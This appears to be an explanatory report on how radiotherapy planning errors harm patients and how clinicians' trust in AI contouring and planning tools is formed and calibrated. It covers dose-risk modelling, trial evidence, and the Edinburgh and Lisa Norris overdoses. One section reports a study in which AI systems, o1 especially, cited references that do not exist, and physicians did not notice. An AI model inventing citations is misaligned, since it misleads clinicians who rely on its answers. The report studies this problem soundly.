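An undetected error in a plan can harm the patient in two ways. If the target gets too low a dose, tumour cells may survive and the cancer may come back. If healthy tissue gets too high a dose, the patient may suffer toxicity, which doctors grade from 1 (mild) to 5 (fatal). The table lists common errors and their usual effect on dose.

| Error that reaches treatment | Dose to the target | Dose to healthy tissue |
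|---|---|---|
| Margin or target outline too small | Too low at the edge | Usually lower than planned for the correct target |
| Target outline too large, or a stray region marked as tumour | Usually adequate | Too high |
| Organ outline that leaves out part of the organ | Usually adequate | Too high in the missing part |
| Prescription too high | Higher than intended | Too high |
| Prescription too low | Too low | Lower than intended |
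| Wrong side of the body or wrong isocentre | Too low | Too high |

Some errors make part of the plan look better. A 3 mm margin around the prostate underdoses the edge of the true target, but it also reduces the dose to the rectum, so a reviewer who looks mainly at doses to healthy organs may prefer the faulty plan.

Rectal bleeding or a relapse can start months or years after treatment. Some patients bleed or relapse even when the plan was correct, so a doctor who sees either has little reason to suspect an error. Many estimates of harm are therefore risks calculated from the dose.

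### How dose becomes a risk of injury

The Lyman-Kutcher-Burman model reduces the uneven dose in an organ to a single number, then converts that number into the probability of a particular injury. *Quantifying Unnecessary Normal Tissue Complication Risks due to Suboptimal Planning* (Moore, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) used the model to study rectal injury after prostate radiotherapy.

The single number is the effective dose, the uniform dose that would carry the same risk as the uneven one:

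effective dose = (v₁ × D₁^(1/n) + v₂ × D₂^(1/n) + …)^n

Each v is the share of the organ that receives the dose D. If n is 1, the effective dose is the average dose. The closer n is to 0, the more the effective dose depends on the part of the organ that receives the highest dose.

The model then compares the effective dose with TD50, the dose that would injure half of patients:

t = (effective dose − TD50) ÷ (m × TD50)

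The parameter m controls how steeply the risk rises with dose. The risk is the share of a standard bell curve below t, so it is 50% when t is 0, 16% when t is −1 and 2% when t is −2.

Moore and colleagues took their parameters for rectal toxicity of grade 2 (moderate) or worse from QUANTEC, a review of how healthy tissue responds to radiation. The values are TD50 = 76.9 gray, m = 0.13 and n = 0.09, so m × TD50 is almost exactly 10 gray.

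Suppose 10% of a patient's rectum receives 75 gray, 20% receives 60 gray and 70% receives 30 gray. These doses are invented, but they suit a prescription of nearly 80 gray. The average is 40.5 gray, while the effective dose is much higher because n is close to 0:

(0.10 × 75^(1/0.09) + 0.20 × 60^(1/0.09) + 0.70 × 30^(1/0.09))^0.09 ≈ 61.8 gray

t = (61.8 − 76.9) ÷ 10 ≈ −1.51, which gives a risk of 6.6%

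Suppose the target outline bulges towards the rectum, and half of the tissue that should have received 60 gray receives 75. The average dose rises by only 1.5 gray, but the effective dose rises by 3.3 gray to 65.1. The risk of a moderate or severe injury rises to 11.9%, which is about five more patients in every 100 treated this way.

A wrong prescription does more damage. If every dose in the original plan is 10% too high, the effective dose rises to 68.0 gray and the risk to 18.7%, almost three times the original. The RPA's prostate form permits the same 10% error, 66 gray instead of 60. However, these parameters are for sessions of about 2 gray, so they don't apply directly to that treatment. A 60 gray prostate schedule normally uses fewer, larger sessions, which do more damage for the same total dose.

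### How uncertain the risk is

Moore and colleagues also fitted TD50 and m to their own patients. Their best estimates were close to the QUANTEC values, but the 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 72.1 to 100.8 gray for TD50 and 0.06 to 0.33 for m. The table repeats the example with their estimates.

| Parameters | Original plan | Larger hot region | All doses 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUANTEC values | 6.6% | 11.9% | 18.7% |
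| Best fit to the trial patients | 3.5% | 8.5% | 16.0% |
| Both at their lower limits | 0.9% | 5.3% | 17.2% |
| Both at their upper limits | 12.1% | 14.2% | 16.2% |

The limits are only a rough guide, because one parameter could be low while the other is high. Risk rises with dose in all four rows, but a 10% overdose could add 4 percentage points or 16. The model is more useful for ranking two plans for the same patient than for estimating that patient's chance of injury.

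The calculation is based on how much of the rectum receives each dose but not which part, and it assumes that the rectum stays where it was on the planning scan. It also can't correct a bad contour, so if the contour omits the wall of the rectum nearest the prostate, the calculation leaves out the tissue most likely to bleed.

### Avoidable rectal risk in a prostate trial

RTOG 0126 compared a high and a standard radiation dose for prostate cancer in 1,532 patients between 2004 and 2010. Moore and colleagues examined 219 patients from the high-dose group who were treated with intensity-modulated radiotherapy, which shapes the dose closely around the target. People made the treatment plans for the prescribed dose of 79.2 gray in 44 sessions.

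The researchers wanted to know how much rectal risk better planning could have avoided. They used a statistical model that predicts the dose to each part of the rectum from its distance to the planning target volume (PTV). They trained it on the 22 plans that came closest to the best achievable rectal dose, so its predictions represented roughly the best tenth of planning in the trial. They then calculated the injury risk from each patient's actual dose and from the predicted one:

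excess risk = risk from the plan used − risk from the achievable plan

The average excess risk was 4.7 percentage points. It was at least 5 points for 94 patients (43%), at least 10 points for 20 patients and at least 15 points for two. Within three years, 15.1% of the trial's patients on this type of treatment had bowel or rectal toxicity of grade 2 or worse, so better planning might have prevented almost a third of these cases.

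To check that the lower doses were achievable, Moore and colleagues replanned 30 of the patients, including ten of the best plans and ten of the worst. The new plans kept the same share of the PTV at the full prescribed dose and reached the predicted rectal sparing in all but one case, but they made the dose inside the target less even.

Many of the poorer plans had met the trial's limits for the rectum. Planners tended to do better for patients whose anatomy made the limits hard to meet, perhaps because they stopped working on an easy plan once it passed. A reviewer who checks only the limits would approve these poorer plans, even though better ones were possible with little downside.

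The excess risk is calculated, and the evidence from patients is weaker. Moore and colleagues compared two groups of 73 patients with similar anatomy. Ten patients with poorer plans had late rectal toxicity, compared with six with better plans. The difference is in the expected direction, but chance could easily explain it (p = 0.21). A study would need roughly 500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Three of the researchers, including Moore, had funding or licensing agreements with Varian, which sells planning software.

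### Tumour control and survival in trials

The evidence on underdosed tumours comes more directly from patients. TROG 02.02, a large international trial, tested the drug tirapazamine alongside radiotherapy and cisplatin for advanced head and neck cancer. A quality assurance centre reviewed the radiotherapy plans and recommended changes, and a trial committee reviewed them all again after treatment.

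The committee found that the plans of 25% of patients did not comply with the protocol. All the plans that hospitals had changed as recommended complied. The reviewers judged that the departures from protocol were likely to have a major effect on tumour control in 12% of all patients.

Among patients who received at least 60 gray, 87 had plans with a major deficiency and 502 had plans that complied from the start. Two years later, 50% of the first group were alive, compared with 70% of the second. The cancer had not returned or progressed in or near the treated area in 54% of the first group, compared with 78% of the second. Patients with deficient plans died at about twice the rate of the others (hazard ratio 1.99). If the deficient plans caused the whole difference in survival, they would account for about 2.4 deaths within two years for every 100 patients in the trial (12% × 20 percentage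 points).

Ohri, Shen and colleagues (2013), in *Radiotherapy Protocol Deviations and Clinical Outcomes*, pooled results of this kind from cooperative group trials. According to HospiMedica's *Deviation from Radiation Protocols May Result in Treatment Failure and Even Death*, the analysis included more than 2,000 patients with medulloblastoma (a brain tumour), Ewing's sarcoma, or cancer of the lung, pancreas, or head and neck. *Quality of radiotherapy reporting in randomized controlled trials of prostate cancer* reports that the share of patients with deviations ranged from 8% to 71% and that the hazard ratio for death was 1.74. The head and neck trial was probably TROG 02.02, in which case the analysis is not fully independent confirmation of that trial's results.

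A range of 8% to 71% suggests that the definition of a deviation varied widely between trials. The pooled figure therefore mixes small deviations with large ones and can't be applied to a particular error, such as a margin that is 3 mm too small.

Some evidence also suggests that more errors do more harm. *Inter-clinician delineation variation for a new highly-conformal flank target volume in children* cites a review of 174 patients with medulloblastoma in which the risk of relapse correlated strongly with the number of major deviations in the target volume.

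### Poor plans or poor centres

*Radiation Therapy Protocol Deviations in Clinical Trials Associated with Treatment Failure* (2012), a press release from Ohri's hospital, Montefiore Einstein, quotes him as saying that deviations "result in" a 75% increase in disease progression and death. That wording is too strong because patients weren't randomly assigned to good and bad plans. Hospitals that plan badly may also be worse at giving chemotherapy, managing side effects or getting patients through treatment without interruptions.

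In TROG 02.02, 29.8% of patients at centres that enrolled fewer than five had a major deficiency in their plan, compared with 5.4% at centres that enrolled 20 or more. This difference could distort a comparison of survival between patients with deficient and good plans. In a hypothetical trial with 300 patients at small centres and 700 at large ones, assume that two-year survival is 55% at small centres and 72% at large ones, and that plan quality has no effect. With TROG's deficiency rates, 70% of the patients with deficient plans would come from small centres, compared with 24% of the others. Survival would be 60% with a deficient plan and 68% with a good one.

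The type of centre alone can therefore produce a gap of 8 percentage points. Survival at small and large centres would have to differ by about 43 points to produce the full 20-point gap in this example, which is hard to believe. The plans probably caused some of the extra deaths in TROG 02.02, but the trial can't show how many.

Difficult anatomy could also lead to both a poor plan and a poor outcome. A doctor may knowingly underdose part of a tumour to protect the organ beside it. Moore and colleagues excluded six plans with low target coverage from their analysis, and in five of them coverage was low to protect the rectum. This explanation fits TROG 02.02 less well, because major deficiencies there were unrelated to where in the head and neck the tumour was or how far it had spread.

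Not every trial has found a link between protocol deviations and patient outcomes. *Protocol compliance in a multicentric phase III trial investigating scheduled adaptive radiotherapy* (de Leeuw, Giralt and colleagues, 2024) found no significant relation between adherence to the experimental treatment and control of head and neck tumours (p = 0.15). Most of the deviations were specific to particular institutions, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of the plan from that of the hospital. De Pietro and colleagues analysed 672 patients from the MIRAGE glioblastoma trial after treatment and also found no link between protocol deviations and survival or toxicity. Both trials had quality assurance programmes, which may have removed the worst plans. TROG's reviewers, by contrast, singled out the deficiencies they expected to matter most.

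Review makes it harder to collect evidence of what errors do to patients, because staff correct the serious errors they find. *Radiotherapy quality assurance of the prospective randomised EORTC-1219/DAHANCA-29 trial* (Alyamani, Abrunhosa-Branquinho et al., 2025) reports that reviewers' feedback raised the share of acceptable contours from 69% to 93% in 147 cases of head and neck cancer. The most common problem was the boundary of the lymph node regions in the neck. The researchers say the clinical effect of these errors remains unclear. They could not even measure how much the corrections changed the dose, because only about 20 patients had complete plans based on the unacceptable contours.

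### A doubled dose in Edinburgh

Accident investigations describe individual errors in much more detail. In September 2015, a patient at the Edinburgh Cancer Centre received twice the prescribed dose to the neck. The Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* (2016) explains how the error passed three checks. No AI was involved, but one of the checks was the kind of independent computer calculation that clinics also use for automated plans.

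The patient had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and a collapsed vertebra causing pain and disability. The oncologist correctly prescribed 20 gray in five daily sessions, half from each side of the neck. A radiographer then had to calculate how much radiation each beam should deliver at the skin, given that only 82.6% of it would reach the vertebra, 5.5 cm deep.

With two beams, the vertebra receives 82.6% twice, or 165.2% of the skin dose on one side. The radiographer forgot to double the percentage:

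correct skin dose per side = 20 ÷ 1.652 ≈ 12.1 gray

calculated skin dose per side = 20 ÷ 0.826 ≈ 24.2 gray

This became a setting of 493 monitor units (the machine's units of output) for each beam at each session. The correct setting was about 246.

A second radiographer repeated the calculation independently, using the same method, and made the same mistake. The hospital's rules called for this approach, although the usual advice is to check a calculation by a different method.

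Staff then entered the plan into RadCalc, a program that calculates the settings separately, and it correctly showed a large disagreement. The radiographers believed that RadCalc "did not work well" for this arrangement of beams, so they assumed the program was wrong and asked a physicist for help without rechecking their own figures.

At some point, somebody changed the dose for each beam in RadCalc from 2 gray to 4. The Scottish Government's inspector could not establish who did it or why. RadCalc then calculated 488 monitor units, within 1% of the wrong setting, and staff took this as confirmation. The change made a visible error harder to detect because RadCalc's check now contained the same mistake as the plan.

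Two signs of trouble remained. Changing the dose normally triggers a warning that the beams together exceed the prescribed dose by 100%, and another screen showed 200% where staff should have expected 100%. The physicist told the inspector that the warning sometimes appeared for other reasons and hadn't alarmed him.

The patient received 40 gray in five sessions of 8 gray. Larger doses per session do disproportionately more damage to healthy tissue, so the biological effect more than doubled. Staff discovered the error 11 days after treatment ended. Based on the dose, the inspector concluded that there had been "a significant possibility of serious harm", but this does not establish that the patient was injured.

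The Scottish Government's report recommended that the second calculation use a different method from the first and that all operators retrain on RadCalc. The hospital had changed its instructions for the program seven months before the accident without retraining anyone.

### When a new system repeats an error

The same inspector had investigated the overdose of Lisa Norris, a 15-year-old with a brain tumour, at the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow. The Scottish Executive's *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment* (2006) records that she was treated between 5 and 31 January 2006. Her dose was 58% higher than intended.

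*Resilience Needed, or Just Good Old Testing?* (Epstein, 2010), a commentary on the official investigation, traces the error to a software upgrade. Before the upgrade, staff entered machine settings as the output needed for each 100 centigray (1 gray) of dose. Afterward, the system could transfer settings electronically, and staff began to work with the output for the patient's whole daily dose. The treatment form still used the old unit, so somebody had to convert the figure. Nobody converted Norris's figure, and the senior staff who checked the form missed the mistake.

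The hospital planned only five treatments of this type between the upgrade and the discovery of the error. In one, the daily dose was exactly 100 centigray, so the old and new figures were identical and the missing conversion did no harm. In another, a senior planner who had never done this type of treatment noticed that the units didn't match and corrected them. Epstein suggests that the planner's inexperience made him look more carefully. The hospital discovered the earlier error only when a radiographer asked about an unrelated label on a later plan.

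The upgrade was meant to reduce copying mistakes, but it also gave people fewer chances to look at the numbers. Kisling and colleagues found the same trade-off in the RPA.

Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose* reports that Norris suffered serious radiation burns. She died in October 2006. Epstein attributes her death to the accident, whereas the inspector attributes it to the tumour. Even after a large overdose and a full investigation, it can be hard to tell how much the error contributed to a patient's outcome.

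A single fault in a planning system can affect many patients. The UK government's *Radiotherapy error and near miss reporting* describes a British case in which a new system applied a correction that staff were already applying themselves. As a result, 1,045 patients treated between 1982 and 1991 received 5% to 30% less radiation than intended. Underdosing causes no burns, which may help explain why the error lasted nine years.

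### Outcomes after AI planning

No published study appears to have measured how a known type of AI planning error affects toxicity or tumour control. The tests with planted errors measured only detection or the computed dose, and most of the faulty plans were never used to treat a patient. For plans written by language models, the closest evidence is the follow-up of patients at Penda's clinics, which found no significant difference in how they felt.

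The harm from AI errors is therefore inferred from human-made plans. Part of that inference is sound because tissue responds to the dose it receives. If an AI outline and a human outline underdose the same part of a tumour by the same amount, the risk of relapse should be the same. The inference doesn't extend to how often such errors occur or how they are distributed. A flaw in a widely used model could shift the same contour edge at many hospitals, whereas one doctor's unusual habit affects that doctor's patients.

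Automation could also prevent harm. The high rate of major deficiencies at small centres in TROG 02.02 suggests that a consistent planning system might help most where staff see few cases of a particular cancer. No one has measured the size of either effect.

Ordinary outcome statistics are unlikely to reveal what missed errors do to patients. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 prostate patients, and 10 of them have a missed error that raises the risk of rectal injury from 6.6% to 11.9%. The errors would cause about half an additional injury, in addition to the 66 expected without them. To detect this effect, researchers would need to record which plans contained errors, combine records from many hospitals and follow patients for years.

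Incident reports are less useful for measuring harm to patients than their number suggests. The UK government analysed 9,680 voluntary reports from a period ending in June 2020, concerning equipment, room design and other parts of radiotherapy that patients don't usually see. It classed 97.7% as having little or no effect on the patient's outcome. ASTRO, the American Society for Radiation Oncology, describes a near miss in which routine quality checks caught a typing error that could have caused a fatal overdose.

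### Using predicted toxicity to choose plans for review

Peer reviewers often have only a few minutes for each patient, so it would help to know which plans need more time. One research group trained two models on 7,142 plans from 3,881 patients to predict which treatments would have problems. The models were a small neural network and a form of logistic regression that selects the most useful inputs. The inputs included age, smoking, other illnesses, the dose per session and the machine settings.

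The researchers had no toxicity records, so they used unfinished treatment as a proxy. They counted a plan as abnormal if the patient had not received all its sessions, which happened in 8.1% of cases. Side effects are one reason for stopping, but staff may also replace a plan because the tumour has shrunk.

On plans not used to train the models, the regression model detected 37% to 70% of the interrupted treatments, depending on the part of the body, with a specificity of 59% to 78%. Even if a model had both the 70% detection rate and the 78% specificity, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct at the test set's interruption rate of 8.8%. The regression model's highest accuracy was 76%, for brain tumours. A model that flagged no brain plans would have been 91% accurate but would have detected no interruptions.

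A patient can have a high risk of interruption even when the plan has no errors. An older smoker with a large tumour may struggle to finish even the best treatment, and a reviewer can do little about it. Moore and colleagues' method is better suited to choosing plans for correction because it estimates how much of the risk a different plan could remove. They suggest building such patient-specific checks into the quality assurance of clinical trials.

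However, their method depends on correct contours. If the prostate margin is too small, the high dose lies further from the rectum and the calculated risk falls. A department that reviewed only the plans with the highest predicted rectal toxicity would tend to miss such a plan. To find it, the department would also need to measure target coverage on an independently made planning target volume (PTV).

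## How errors change clinicians' trust

Clinicians rarely learn about the errors they miss, because a relapse or injury years later doesn't show that the plan caused it. Their trust in the software therefore depends mostly on the errors they notice, which may not be representative of the ones they miss.

### Stated trust and trust in practice

Stated trust is what clinicians report in surveys and interviews, for example when they rate a tool from 1 to 5. Clinicians also show trust by how often they accept the software's output unedited and how much they change the rest. The two measures can differ. *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy* notes that studies have reported high acceptability for AI contours, although staff still change them considerably.

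Clinicians' trust is well placed, or calibrated, when they accept correct output and reject or edit wrong output, so more trust is not always better. *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating AI decision support, argues that researchers rarely study over-trust and under-trust together. It says researchers look for ways to increase trust when clinicians reject AI advice and patients do worse, but examine the algorithm when clinicians accept bad advice.

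An acceptance rate alone can't show whether trust is well placed. Suppose software drafts 100 treatment plans and 80 are right. One reviewer accepts the 80 right plans and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 64 right plans and 16 wrong ones. Both accept 80% of the plans, but the second accepts right and wrong plans at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot experiment, mostly with nurses. The participants stated less trust in wrong AI recommendations than in correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six correct ones. If 10 of every 100 recommendations were wrong, people who behaved this way would accept 5 of the wrong ones and reject about 15 of the correct ones.

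Lower trust may protect clinicians from wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, incorrect AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who trusted the AI less. But the radiographers were also more experienced, which could explain the difference. Ignoring the AI completely would still have been a mistake, because its feedback improved both groups' accuracy overall, even though the model performed poorly.

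### Why visible errors may count for more

A visible error may lower trust even if it is harmless. For example, a physician who sees a ragged edge far from the target may start to doubt the software's other contours. A wrong 3 mm margin can do more harm but does not lower trust if nobody notices it.

If trust works this way, improving the software could make clinicians' trust less accurate. Suppose a system makes six visible errors and four subtle ones in every 100 plans, and reviewers notice 90% of the visible errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or about 5.8 errors in total. If the developers then fix all the visible errors, reviewers notice only 0.4. The true error rate has fallen by 60%, but the rate that reviewers see has fallen by 93%. Reviewers who relaxed their checks in line with the errors they saw would check too little for the subtle errors that remain.

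Experiments support only parts of this account. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of earlier research, cites studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI system make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected. This suggests people can overreact to errors they notice. The review also found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies, so clinicians trust AI too much in some settings.

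The experiment with nurses gives mixed evidence on whether the effect carries over to the next case. Participants who trusted one recommendation tended to trust the next, but this doesn't show that the first judgment caused the second. Trust declined over one series of cases but not the other.

No published experiment appears to have directly compared how harmless visible errors and harmful subtle ones affect clinicians' trust. Researchers could test this by showing each kind to a separate group of reviewers, then measuring how often each group accepts later correct and incorrect plans.

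### Invented references and satisfied doctors

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026) provides some evidence that errors don't reduce clinicians' trust when nobody checks for them. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital each put five real treatment dilemmas to three AI systems: GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, which is designed for medicine. They knew which system had produced each answer. Each physician then submitted five new dilemmas and rated four answers to each, three from the AI systems and one from a human researcher, without knowing their sources.

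The AI answers received a median rating of 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90), so knowing that an AI had produced them made no detectable difference. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about half a point and could have missed a smaller one. The questions also differed between the stages.

The quality of the references had little effect on the ratings. Of the 1,344 references in the AI answers, 22% did not exist. The share was 65% for o1 and zero for OpenEvidence, but the physicians were no less satisfied with o1 than with OpenEvidence. They rated the human answers higher than the AI answers for reliability, new information and clarity, but the overall ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.10).

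A quick search would expose an invented reference, so the physicians probably either didn't search or didn't mind. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suspect automation bias. The physicians may instead have judged the advice from their own knowledge and paid little attention to the references, which would be reasonable if the advice was sound.

The study can't show how errors change clinicians' trust, because the researchers tested only the references, not whether the advice was correct. MedINT's *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), a press release from a company that collaborated on the study, claims that satisfaction did not correlate with "factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness", but the published paper doesn't support that claim. Several of the researchers work for the study's sponsor. The ratings measure stated trust, and nobody used the answers to guide a patient's care.

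### Editing less than at the start

In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues measured trust in practice at a cancer centre in Cyprus. They compared the AI's original contours with the versions in the finished plans of more than 400 patients from 2023 and 2024. Four radiographers had edited the contours of organs at risk. They compared the amount of editing with the amount at commissioning, when the centre tested the software before routine use.

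They used the surface Dice coefficient, the share of two contours' surfaces that lie within a set tolerance of each other. A higher value means less editing, and a value of 1 means nobody moved any part of the contour by more than the tolerance.

Staff edited 13 of 14 structures less in routine use than at commissioning. For the brain, three of the four radiographers corrected the contours less, and the fourth made similar corrections. In July 2024, the researchers showed the radiographers the interim results. Over the next ten days, the average share of the surface outside the tolerance rose from 5% to 34% for one of the three who had been editing less.

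Doolan and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in automation bias. However, their report is a short conference poster, and the change occurred in one radiographer over ten days. The radiographer may have edited more because colleagues were measuring the edits, and the effect may not have lasted.

Less editing can also be an improvement. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that staff may edit automatic contours to make them look more like human ones, with little effect on the plan. Radiographers may have done this at commissioning and later learned which differences they could ignore, or they may have stopped correcting real errors. Physicians in the Essen experiment left most of the error in place even when their only task was to correct the target.

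To distinguish these explanations, a department could have someone outline a sample of organs by hand without seeing the AI's contours. If trust is well placed, staff should make fewer edits where the AI's contours are right but still correct them where they are wrong.

The Royal College recommends running the software on a local library of scans at least once a year. This can reveal a change in the software, but not a change in how staff review its output. The College is concerned about review fatigue, in which people become so familiar with a system that they fail to report an error that gradually becomes more common.

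### Prostate plans in testing and in use

Chris McIntosh, Tom Purdie and colleagues tested how physicians' choices change when a real patient's treatment depends on them. Their 2021 study at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto used software that based each new prostate cancer plan on the plans of similar patients, drawn from 99 the hospital had already treated. UHN, the hospital's parent network, describes the study in *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021).

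Radiation oncologists chose between a machine-learning plan and a human plan for each of 100 patients, without knowing which was which. Half of the patients had already finished treatment, so the choice did not affect their care. The other half were about to start, and the hospital would treat them with the chosen plan.

The oncologists considered 89% of the machine-learning plans acceptable and preferred them in 72% of cases overall. This preference fell from 83% of cases in the exercise to 61% in real treatment. Hospital Healthcare, a trade publication, gives a p-value of 0.02 for this drop. If each group had 50 choices, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 5 to 39 percentage points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

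The share of plans judged acceptable seems to have fallen much less. Dutch researchers later reported that it was 86% in McIntosh's prospective phase. Together with the overall figure of 89%, this implies about 92% in the exercise. The oncologists apparently still considered most of the machine's plans good enough, but were less inclined to choose them over a human plan.

Distrust of AI itself is an unlikely explanation, because the oncologists didn't know who or what had made each plan, although they may have recognised differences in style. In *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), Purdie suggested instead that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians seemed to choose the one more like those they had used before. Choosing an unfamiliar plan carries no risk in an exercise, but in real treatment the oncologist is responsible for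 the result.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the researchers could not fully account for the drop. The two groups also had different patients, though they were similar in age and disease. The researchers had no independent way to tell which plan was better for a patient, so the extra caution may have been justified or may have kept some patients from getting a better plan.

According to UHN, the hospital later used machine-learning plans for most of its prostate patients. The software took about six months to build, but getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. Staff introduced it in stages and shared results with the oncologists. Purdie told Borfitz that it also helped to present the plans in the planning system that physicians already used. He and McIntosh receive royalties from RaySearch, which makes that system.

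### What later deployments found

Researchers in Groningen in the Netherlands saw a similar drop with AI plans for proton therapy, which uses a beam of protons instead of X-rays. *Proceedings to the 61st Annual Conference of the Particle Therapy Cooperative Group* reports that reviewers preferred the AI plan for all ten patients in a retrospective test, but for only five of eight in a prospective one. These samples are too small to be convincing by themselves.

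The drop isn't inevitable. In *Automated treatment planning systems should be designed to minimize human intervention* (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026), Cardenas cites an earlier study by Hansen and colleagues. Clinicians in that study made blinded choices for 30 consecutive head and neck patients and picked the automated plan for 29. The automated plans reduced organ doses by 0.5 to 6.5 gray. This fits Purdie's explanation, since familiarity should matter less when one plan is clearly better.

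Personal preference also strongly affects clinicians' trust. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, oncologists considered 90–95% of the AI plans acceptable, but two of them almost never preferred the AI plan and two often did. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists accepted every automated plan, but for tumours in the outer part of the lung, one preferred the automated plan in 62.5% of cases and the other in 37.5%. A hospital's average preference may therefore depend heavily on who reviews the plans.

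An acceptance rate for AI plans is also hard to interpret without one for human plans. For *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script*, Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians at Stanford to review an automated plan and a manual plan for each of ten earlier head and neck patients, without saying which was which. The physicians' ratings were favourable 94% of the time for automated plans and 86% of the time for manual ones. The manual plans were the clinical plans for those patients, so a reviewer who rejects one AI plan in ten isn't necessarily biased against AI.

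Planners sometimes edit AI plans that already meet every goal. In a breast cancer study cited in the debate, 37 of 50 AI plans met all the goals without changes, but staff still adjusted about 13 (35%) of those. Harms argues that goals don't capture everything a planner can judge by looking at the dose. Cardenas responds that routine tweaking adds variation and work without necessarily improving care. We can't tell who is right from the number of edits, because it doesn't measure whether the edited plans were better for the patients.

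Groningen has since used AI planning routinely. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians accepted the plans of all 78 patients over 28 months. But a planner had first spent about two hours adjusting each plan, so the 100% acceptance rate doesn't apply to the AI's unedited output. The adjustments reduced the predicted risk of side effects by only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

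For every fifth patient, a planner also made a complete manual plan for a blinded comparison. Van Bruggen and colleagues suggest reducing this to every tenth patient as trust grows. That would save one to two days of work for each manual plan skipped, but it would also leave clinicians with less of the evidence their trust should be based on. If 5% of the AI plans had a fault that only this comparison could reveal, the 16 manual plans in the study would have had a 56% chance of exposing at least one, and eight would have had a 34% chance. The comparison would not expose errors in the contours if the manual plan used the same contours.

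### What staff say in surveys

Surveys of radiotherapy staff provide more information about use and convenience than about whether trust in AI is well placed. For example, the surveys by Vorbach and colleagues and by Sohn and colleagues show which tasks staff use AI for. Staff may use it more for contouring than for planning because they trust it more there, but AI planning is also less widely available, so use doesn't show how much they trust it.

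Staff seem to find automated plans more useful when they can easily modify them. In a 2020–2021 survey that Harms cites, 62% of medical dosimetrists, the specialists who prepare radiotherapy plans in many American clinics, said automated plans were less useful because they were hard to modify. These dosimetrists didn't necessarily distrust the plans, since a planner can have good reasons for wanting to modify one. Harms concludes that planners need to work with the software regularly to understand its faults. Cardenas thinks developers should improve the first draft so that planners rarely need to change it.

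To measure whether trust is well placed, researchers would have to ask staff how often they think the software is wrong, then compare their answers with the software's measured error rate in the same clinic.

### Telling reviewers what they missed

The main argument for telling reviewers about errors they missed is that they otherwise have no reason to change how they check. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study about chest X-rays, found that clinicians develop trust by repeatedly comparing the AI's output with their own interpretation. A reviewer who misses an error sees no disagreement to learn from. Reviewers can learn some of this by training on deliberately poor plans, but they won't learn which errors they miss in their own patients' plans.

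The Royal College suggests that staff report discrepancies in a standard way and hold regular review meetings. It also wants staff to discuss cases with poor automatic contours at peer review meetings. These meetings would mostly cover errors that somebody noticed. To find the errors that everyone missed, a department needs an independent check, such as outlining a sample of organs by hand for comparison.

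There is little direct evidence that feedback works. Doolan and colleagues found that one radiographer edited more, but they did not show whether the edits were better. In Court and colleagues' study, a physicist started flagging margins partway through, which is similarly weak evidence.

Feedback could also lower trust too much. If clinicians react strongly to visible errors, a monthly list of serious misses might lead them to redraw good contours or reject good plans. Staff might also hesitate to report errors if they expect colleagues to blame them.

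Reporting the number of cases checked along with the number of missed errors would reduce this risk. For example, a department might tell a radiographer that an independent check of 200 unedited contours found six errors that mattered, four of them at the lower end of the spinal cord. The radiographer could then check that area more carefully without distrusting every contour. The department should also report how many edits made no useful difference, so that staff don't learn to change contours just to look careful.

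Feedback also needs to reach the right people. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* notes that several professions outline organs, so feedback sent only to the oncologist who approves the contours may never reach the person who edits them.

A department could test such a scheme by giving feedback to some reviewers first and the rest a few months later. It would measure how many wrong contours each group corrects and how many right ones it leaves alone. If feedback only makes reviewers more suspicious, they will correct more of the wrong contours but also change more of the right ones.
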